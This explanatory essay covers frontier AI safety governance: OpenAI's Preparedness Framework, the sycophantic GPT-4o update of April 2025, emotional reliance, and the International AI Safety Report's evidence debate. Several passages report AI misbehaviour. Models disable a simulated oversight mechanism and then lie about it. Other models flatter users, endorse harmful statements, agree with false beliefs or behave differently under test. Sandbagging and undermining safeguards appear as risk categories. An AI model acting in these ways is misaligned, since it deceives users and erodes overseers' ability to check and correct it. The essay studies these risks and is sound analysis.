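A developer that takes all 24 of the repository's subdomains seriously must still decide which of them can stop a release. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, a public document that names a few kinds of model ability and sets out the safeguards OpenAI must have before it releases a model that is very good at one of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such a policy.

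OpenAI deliberately keeps its list short because it believes that only a limited number of AI abilities could create new risks of severe harm. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other rules and tests. The safety of this division depends on how well those other rules and tests work, and an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 challenged them.

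### How the list changed

OpenAI published the first version in December 2023. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would grade models from low to critical in each category, and it promised not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The document also included a process for finding catastrophic risks not yet on the list.

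The second version, of 15 April 2025, has three "tracked categories", for which OpenAI tests models and prepares safeguards. It also has five "research categories", for which OpenAI is still working out how harm could happen and how to measure it. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

| Ability | December 2023 | April 2025 | Governance framework, May 2026 |
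|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Listed, threat models still in development |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Listed as harmful manipulation, without tiers |
| Autonomy | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; replication and long-range autonomy under research | Listed as loss of control, with mostly exploratory tiers |

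The other two research categories are sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and undermining safeguards.

The two current documents differ partly because they set different thresholds for harm. The governance framework includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, far less than the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 it announced that it would extend that framework, but the April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version.

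Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the 2025 changes for their clearer categories and their attention to newer threats, such as models that copy themselves, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. The blogger Zvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, and warned that the company's own list of the changes was incomplete. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains.

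### What the five criteria filter out

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

*Plausible* means that someone can describe a causal path from the ability to a severe harm. This requirement usefully excludes worries that are too vague to design a safeguard against, such as "AI goes wrong". It also excludes everything in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, since those scenarios have no known path.

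A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons at least partly because of this criterion. It says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building one would face physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material. The barriers are a reason to think the risk is low, but the secrecy only suggests that OpenAI cannot tell how large the risk is. The criterion makes more sense as a rule for when to set thresholds, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger a safeguard. OpenAI therefore puts such risks under research until it has a test.

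*Severe* means thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This excludes the patient with the melanoma from the first section. The framework is less clear about 10,000 such patients, each of whom had a separate conversation, because it gives no rule for adding up small harms across many users.

*Net new* means that the outcome was impossible with the tools available in, for example, 2021. This criterion excludes crimes that people could already commit just as well without frontier AI. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI changes its scale, its cost or the kind of person who can cause it, so an old crime may qualify if AI makes it cheap enough.

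A harm is *instantaneous or irremediable* if people feel it at once, or if no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has happened. A released pathogen easily meets this criterion, but a gradual loss of jobs probably would not, since governments have years to respond. The loneliness of people who depend on a chatbot for company probably would not either. The criterion assumes that people will notice a slow harm and act on it, which is doubtful for the kinds of harm that incident databases record poorly.

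The remaining risks are sudden, extreme harms that someone can test for in advance. The framework is a reasonable tool for these, and its narrow scope is also useful in practice, because a company that can stop a release for many different reasons may come to treat all of them as negotiable.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each tracked category. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right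 equipment.

Nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack next year, but laboratories can partly test whether a model has crossed a threshold by checking whether it helps with each stage of making a weapon, from conceiving it to releasing it. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, the threshold specifies the scenario and the damage in advance and leaves the probability unestimated. Setting a threshold also lets a company decide how it will respond before it has a valuable product waiting for approval.

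OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. For each one, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on the model's ability. If the scores are unclear, experts may try to misuse the model, or outside specialists may run laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

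A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

That gap became important on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which was also prompted by a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks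 and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and added monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some work on Astra continued under the new rules, while much of the rest stayed paused.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the determination. OpenAI had said beforehand that only a group of testers would at first have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The threshold clearly changed what the company did and put a considerable burden on it. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because the 2025 text called for a halt until a Critical standard existed, and the company wrote much of that standard while it was already working with a model that might require it. A threshold is useful mainly because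 the company sets the rules before it needs them, and OpenAI had done so only in part.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Both "net new" and the biology threshold depend on a comparison. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline, such as existing models or tools, and the choice of baseline can determine the result of the assessment.

For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so a model that helps a novice build a weapon will count as High however many other models can do the same. But the framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep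 its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for a moving baseline is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. Suppose anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain toxin. Blocking the same explanation in ChatGPT would prevent very little harm, because a poisoner would use the other model, and toxicologists and students would lose a useful tool. ChatGPT would look dangerous against a baseline fixed in 2021, even though withdrawing it would save almost nobody.

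The objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the yearly chance of a particular catastrophe is 1 per cent, and each new model raises the current figure by a tenth. The first release adds only 0.1 percentage points, and no single release looks alarming. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and after 20 releases the chance is 1% × 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 per cent. An analyst who compares each model only with its immediate predecessors would approve all 20.

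A related problem arises when companies release similar models at the same time. Suppose either of two models alone would raise the yearly chance from 1 to 3 per cent, and the second adds nothing once the first is available. Each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference given the other's, even though the two releases together have tripled the risk.

OpenAI's conditions deal with part of this problem. The duty to announce a change lets outsiders count the changes, and the duty to stay ahead of the less careful developer prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst. But OpenAI's standards could still decline gradually, because a company can remain slightly better than a competitor whose standards keep falling. The condition about overall risk would prevent this decline if OpenAI measured overall risk from a fixed starting point, but the clause doesn't specify a starting point.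 Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether a single safeguard is worth using, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the public faces, so somebody also has to keep an estimate of total risk.

### Persuasion as a test of the criteria

Persuasion was one of the original four categories. In the 2023 version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. In August 2024, OpenAI judged that GPT-4o had barely crossed from low to medium because of its written arguments, so the category was in use when the company removed it eight months later.

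OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, though it did not say which ones they fail, and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigations of people who misuse them.

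Experiments since then make it possible to check persuasion against the criteria. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, while tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The version that combined the most effective techniques moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26 points. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

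*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could sway voters in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, about 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

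So these experiments measure persuasion in at least one sense, by tracking attitudes among people who had agreed to take part in a study. But under OpenAI's criterion, tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. Suppose a campaign gets 2 per cent of its opponents to talk with such a model, and the model changes the vote of one in 25 of them. The campaign wins over 0.08 per cent of its opponents, which would matter only in a very close election. The limiting factor in this example is how many people will listen, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

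Persuasion fits the other criteria less well. Propaganda is old, although using AI to lobby every voter individually is arguably new in scale and cost. A corrupted election can do enormous damage, but the damage is hard to express in deaths or dollars and usually unfolds over months. OpenAI was therefore probably right that persuasion fails its criteria as written. That settles where the risk belongs in OpenAI's system, but not how dangerous it is, because the criteria favour harms that are sudden and easy to count.

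Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different conclusion five months later. On 22 September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced an expanded list of risks in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The new version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. At such a level, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the new level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version still lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its other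 group of risks covers AI that does machine-learning research and AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

DeepMind has also built a way to test for manipulation. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use material that did not involve AI, talk with a model that had no explicit instruction to manipulate, or talk with a model that did. Researchers then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. The study separates efficacy (whether the manipulation works) from propensity (how often the model attempts it). Developers need to guard against malicious users if a model manipulates well but only when told to, and to train the model differently if it manipulates unprompted.

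The two companies differ less in practice than in their lists. DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory, and OpenAI uses the same word for the entry in its governance framework. They disagree mainly about when to look for the risk. DeepMind tests models before release, while OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better, because influence campaigns depend on accounts, audiences and coordination that don't exist in a laboratory. OpenAI's argument is a good one for organised campaigns, but monitoring for misuse is much less likely to catch a model that influences its own users without anyone having planned it.

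Anthropic had an even shorter list in 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that carries out AI research on its own. It kept cyberattacks under review without a formal threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered persuasion too poorly understood to include. This reason for excluding it is close to OpenAI's "measurable" criterion and has the same weakness.

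### The update of April 2025

Nine days after OpenAI published the second version of its framework, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful statements. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

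The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on Tuesday, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with far more detail, and few companies have explained a failure of this kind so openly.

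The problem arose in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI uses to train its models after they have learned to produce text. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

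For example, a user might ask a model about a bad business plan, and the model can either answer honestly or flatter the user.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Main signal only | 60% main, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The main signal still gives the honest answer the higher score in both cases. But once the thumbs signal has enough weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total, and training makes the model more likely to give it.

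OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk with each model before release, said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

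The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because user approval had been part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will do well on such a test because of that flattery. The expert testers were a more independent source, because they judged the model against the Model Spec as well as by how pleasant it was. Agreement between two pieces of evidence adds little when they share a flaw, so the testers' dissent deserved more weight than their share of the data.

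Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found the behaviour in five leading AI assistants, and found that people sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. That paper gave its readers reason to worry about a new reward signal based on user approval. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

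So OpenAI had thought of the risk. A company can list a risk, include it in its published principles and have staff who are aware of it, yet have no test for it that can block a release. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while its tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, served mainly to track progress. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the process for approving releases.

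The Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem either. The risk from sycophancy is plausible and measurable, but the harm builds slowly and is spread over many private conversations. Keeping persuasion as a category would not necessarily have helped, because the 2023 version covered how well a model could change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think. DeepMind's definition of harmful manipulation refers to misuse, and the April 2025 problem did not involve misuse. But the episode weakens OpenAI's case for handling persuasion through the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy but did not affect the release because OpenAI had no test for it.

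### Emotional reliance and users in distress

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It added tests for sycophancy to the approval process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also admitted that it had underestimated how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

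In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, these percentages correspond to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

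These figures show how many vulnerable people a change in the model's personality can reach, and why a small trial would miss the effect on them. Among 10,000 trial users, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new model made all seven worse and the other 9,993 liked it slightly more, the average rating would rise. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people have such problems anyway and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. The estimates also depend on how OpenAI detects rare and ambiguous signs in text.

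They also show that OpenAI's definition of severe harm is ambiguous. If a more agreeable model led to death or grave injury for one in 400 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 3,000 people, enough to meet the framework's threshold of "thousands". Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be far lower. Whether such a risk could qualify as severe depends on whether OpenAI adds up harms from separate conversations, and over what period.

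Evidence on emotional reliance is still limited. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned people's type of conversation but not their amount of use, so it is unclear how far heavy use made people lonely and how far lonely people used ChatGPT more.

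OpenAI now tests for some of this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced sets of test conversations on emotional reliance and mental health, and used them to compare the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an update from 3 October. OpenAI reported that in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the October version behaved as intended 97 per cent of the time and the August version 50 per cent. The August figure shows that a model released more than three months after the sycophancy episode had a serious weakness in a closely related area, which OpenAI measured only once it had built the test. It doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong, because OpenAI had chosen hard cases and another language model did the grading.

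By September 2026, emotional reliance was one of six areas in which OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour towards users under 18, and the new model did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and says it should not encourage dependence in users of any age. These tests grade what the model writes in a difficult conversation. But dependence develops over weeks or months, often through conversations in which every reply would pass the tests. Someone has to follow users over time to detect it.

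## The International AI Safety Report and the dispute over how much evidence is enough

A study that follows users for months may outlast the model they were using, so governments often have to decide what to do about a risk before researchers have finished studying it. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises for governments what researchers know so far. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers eight risks of general-purpose AI. Some, such as fraud, have already harmed people, while the evidence for others comes mostly from laboratory experiments and theory. The report recommends no policies, so it leaves open how much evidence a government should have before it acts. Other researchers have argued about that question, though they agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

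### How the report is written

World leaders asked for the report at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

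A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. China nominated a panel member, but the United States, where developers produced almost two thirds of the notable models of 2024, did not. The companies that comment include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the report discusses. Neither the companies nor the governments can veto a passage, because the writers have full discretion over the content.

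The International AI Safety Report covers "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio's team uses its own judgement and its reviewers' comments to decide which risks fit that definition. By contrast, the MIT team collected the risks it found in 74 frameworks, and OpenAI applies five criteria to each capability.

### What the second edition left out

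The definition is new. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2026 edition dropped after a long consultation. Bengio and colleagues explain that a careful summary of the evidence is most useful where scientific understanding is most limited, which is at the frontier. They add that other bodies also cover the broader effects of AI, especially a scientific panel set up by the United Nations.

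The first reason is a good one if space is limited, because a government doesn't need a hundred experts to learn that hiring software can be biased. But the team applies it inconsistently, since it kept scams and sexual deepfakes, which also have many documented victims. The 2025 edition had listed bias and privacy violations alongside scams as risks that were already causing harm. So "emerging" can't simply mean "uncertain", and the definition doesn't make clear why the report covers only some well-documented harms.

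The omission also matters because people tend to treat an official list as a ranking. Discrimination and toxic content made up the largest share of the recorded incidents Rao and colleagues studied. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition could conclude that bias has become a minor problem, although the report does not claim this.

Splitting the subject between two bodies can also hide connections. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients is both biased and unreliable. The 2026 edition still mentions biased medical information, but as an example of unreliability, and it mentions copyright as something developers may be hiding by keeping their training data secret. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has since appeared, so governments now have two documents to consult and must make these connections themselves.

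### The evidence behind the eight risks

The kind of evidence differs a great deal from one risk to the next.

| Risk | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Incidents and surveys | How common the harm is |
| Influence and manipulation | Experiments on people's beliefs | Effects outside experiments |
| Cyberattacks | Competitions, and attacks that companies have detected | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
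| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of models' knowledge | How far practical obstacles still stop novices |
| Unreliable answers and actions | Documented errors and test scores | How often AI agents fail in use |
| Loss of control | Laboratory experiments and theory | Whether the behaviour carries over to more capable systems |
| Labour market | Employment and hiring data | Who uses AI at work, and which new jobs it creates |
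| Human autonomy | Short studies and usage data | Long-term effects |

The evidence of harm is strongest for fake content. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Criminals have cloned voices to impersonate relatives and tricked executives into transferring millions. Even here, nobody knows the total harm. Victims may be too embarrassed to come forward, and the rising count of incidents comes partly from the OECD's monitor, which relies on press reports.

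There are plenty of figures on the labour market, but they point in different directions. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI use or exposure and overall employment. Other studies found that fewer young people now work in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs. Both findings can be true, because new entrants are a small part of the workforce and a fall in their employment barely changes the total. A government that waited for total employment to change would therefore notice the problem late.

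Loss of control is at the other extreme. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and operates where it has the opportunity. There is some experimental evidence for each of the first two conditions. In one laboratory study, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, so it had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

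The oversight experiment shows what a model can do under an extreme instruction, which is weak evidence of what it would do under an ordinary one. The coin experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but only in a system that could do no damage. Experts who accept both results still disagree about whether a catastrophe is plausible. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause one, partly because agents fail at long tasks. Their evidence for this predates December 2025. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, but METR's figure from last month is about half that, so this part of their assessment is going out of date faster than they could have expected.

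### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI changes faster than evidence about its effects can build up. Governments that act early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful rule.

An early measure can become outdated. For example, some governments impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model below the threshold may now be as capable as one above it.

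Companies face the dilemma too. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all found in 2025 that their tests could not rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, but all three companies released them with stronger safeguards because they could not show that the models were safe. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same test results would have led them to release the models without those safeguards.

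Waiting for more academic research doesn't always produce the missing evidence, because developers hold some of it privately. They know which data they used, what went wrong in training and how their models did on internal tests, and they don't disclose much of this. Some also use internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

### Warm models and the gap between tests and use

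The dilemma is worse because tests before release often don't predict what a model does afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evaluation gap*. A model may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut that is useless in practice. It may also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. Testers can't foresee everything users will try. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

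One of the report's main examples is a study of friendly models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and produced a warmer version of every reply, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They trained five models on these versions, then asked the original and warm models the same questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

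The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The difference grew when the researchers added a personal remark to the question. For example, if a user wrote that they were feeling down about everything and thought the Earth was flat, the original model would correct them, while the warm one would express sympathy and agree.

| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
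| No added remark | 7.4 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |

However, the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on those tests would have found almost no sign of a problem.

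The extra mistakes might have come from the retraining itself and not from the warmth. To check this, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) also retrained three of the five models on terse, unemotional versions of the same replies, as reported in the *Nature* version of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The error rates of these unemotional models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so warmth is the likelier cause.

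Bengio and colleagues give the effect as 10 to 30 percentage points, the range in the study's abstract. The averages in the table are mostly near or below the bottom of that range, so the higher figures must come from particular models and conditions. They also infer that some harms surface only after release. The study doesn't quite support this, because the researchers never observed a released model. They found the problem in a laboratory, using question sets that developers already use, once they thought to look at those sets and add a sad or mistaken user. The lesson is closer to that of OpenAI's sycophantic update, which also passed the tests the company had chosen to run. A medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite is better evidence of a gap between tests and use. The models in that study had strong test scores but still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000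 real interactions.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced models. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on evidence. The publication Transformer pointed out that many of those calling for evidence-based policy at the time doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed the bill.

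Their case doesn't depend on such doubts, though. A law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good, because legislators don't know which measure would work. Suppose they fear that chatbots will help terrorists make a pathogen, and restrict what chatbots may explain about biology. The marginal risk may be small, and a rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA might work much better, since it would also stop terrorists who never use AI. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want research on marginal risk before governments commit to a policy.

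They also propose a way to prepare for risks without agreeing on how likely they are. Researchers and officials would draw up a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a model reaching a certain ability, to policy responses. Someone who expects that ability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. But the plan works only if someone notices when the development has happened, which depends on the same tests that often fail to predict behaviour in use.

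### The case against waiting for it

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and companies publish what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what caused them. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since an engineer's email about a defect can be used against them in court.

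A record without accidents can also mislead, and waiting for proof of danger can mean waiting for an accident. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Those nine successes alone were consistent with a risk as high as 28 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. This comparison is weaker than the rest of their argument. Those industries cast doubt on risks for which there was already good evidence, whereas for some AI risks the evidence may not exist anywhere. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, and a list of false alarms would support the opposite conclusion. They also complain that five of the 17 people who signed the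 2024 statement had business ties that were not disclosed in it, including a vice president at Meta and the founders of several AI companies. Readers should have known this, but it doesn't weaken the argument about ineffective laws.

Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. By their count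 in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that this paperwork would burden developers by saying that the largest ones have already promised to do the most expensive parts. Critics may also fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. They reply that it might, but only if it persuades legislators, and they see no reason to keep a democracy from learning about the products it uses. Both answers are convincing for large companies. A more serious limitation is that a developer can report only the risks it has looked for. In April 2025 OpenAI could have filed a complete account of its release tests without mentioning sycophancy, because the company had no test for it.

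### Where the two sides agree

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize people who would postpone transparency rules for lack of evidence, which Bommasani's group had never proposed. The group set a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. In the same statement, it suggested a register of capable models, asked for research into how much developers should disclose, and called for reports of harm after release. Casper and colleagues object, fairly, that the statement left the role of regulators vague. They also point out that the MIT repository already existed when the group made a taxonomy of risks its first milestone.

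By 2025 the positions were closer still. The same 17 researchers and three others acknowledged that industries had used demands for proof to prevent action, and this time they listed their business ties. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect outsiders who test models in good faith. Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group prepared for Newsom a few months before the state adopted SB 53, a transparency law. Bommasani and Stephen Casper both joined the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The remaining dispute is over when a government should go beyond gathering evidence and restrict what developers do.

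### When acting now beats waiting

A simple calculation shows what that decision depends on. Suppose a rule would cost C = $2 billion, including the benefits people lose, and would prevent an AI-assisted disaster that would cost H = $100 billion. If nobody acts, the disaster has a probability of p = 5 per cent. If the government waits and the danger is real, clear evidence has a probability q of arriving in time to adopt the rule.

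Acting now costs $2 billion whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if it isn't. If it is, the government pays C when the evidence comes in time, and society suffers H when it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

p × [qC + (1 − q)H]

If q is 80 per cent, this comes to 0.05 × (1.6 + 20), or $1.08 billion, and waiting is better. If q is 30 per cent, it comes to 0.05 × (0.6 + 70), or $3.53 billion, and acting now is better. The two choices cost the same when q is about 61 per cent.

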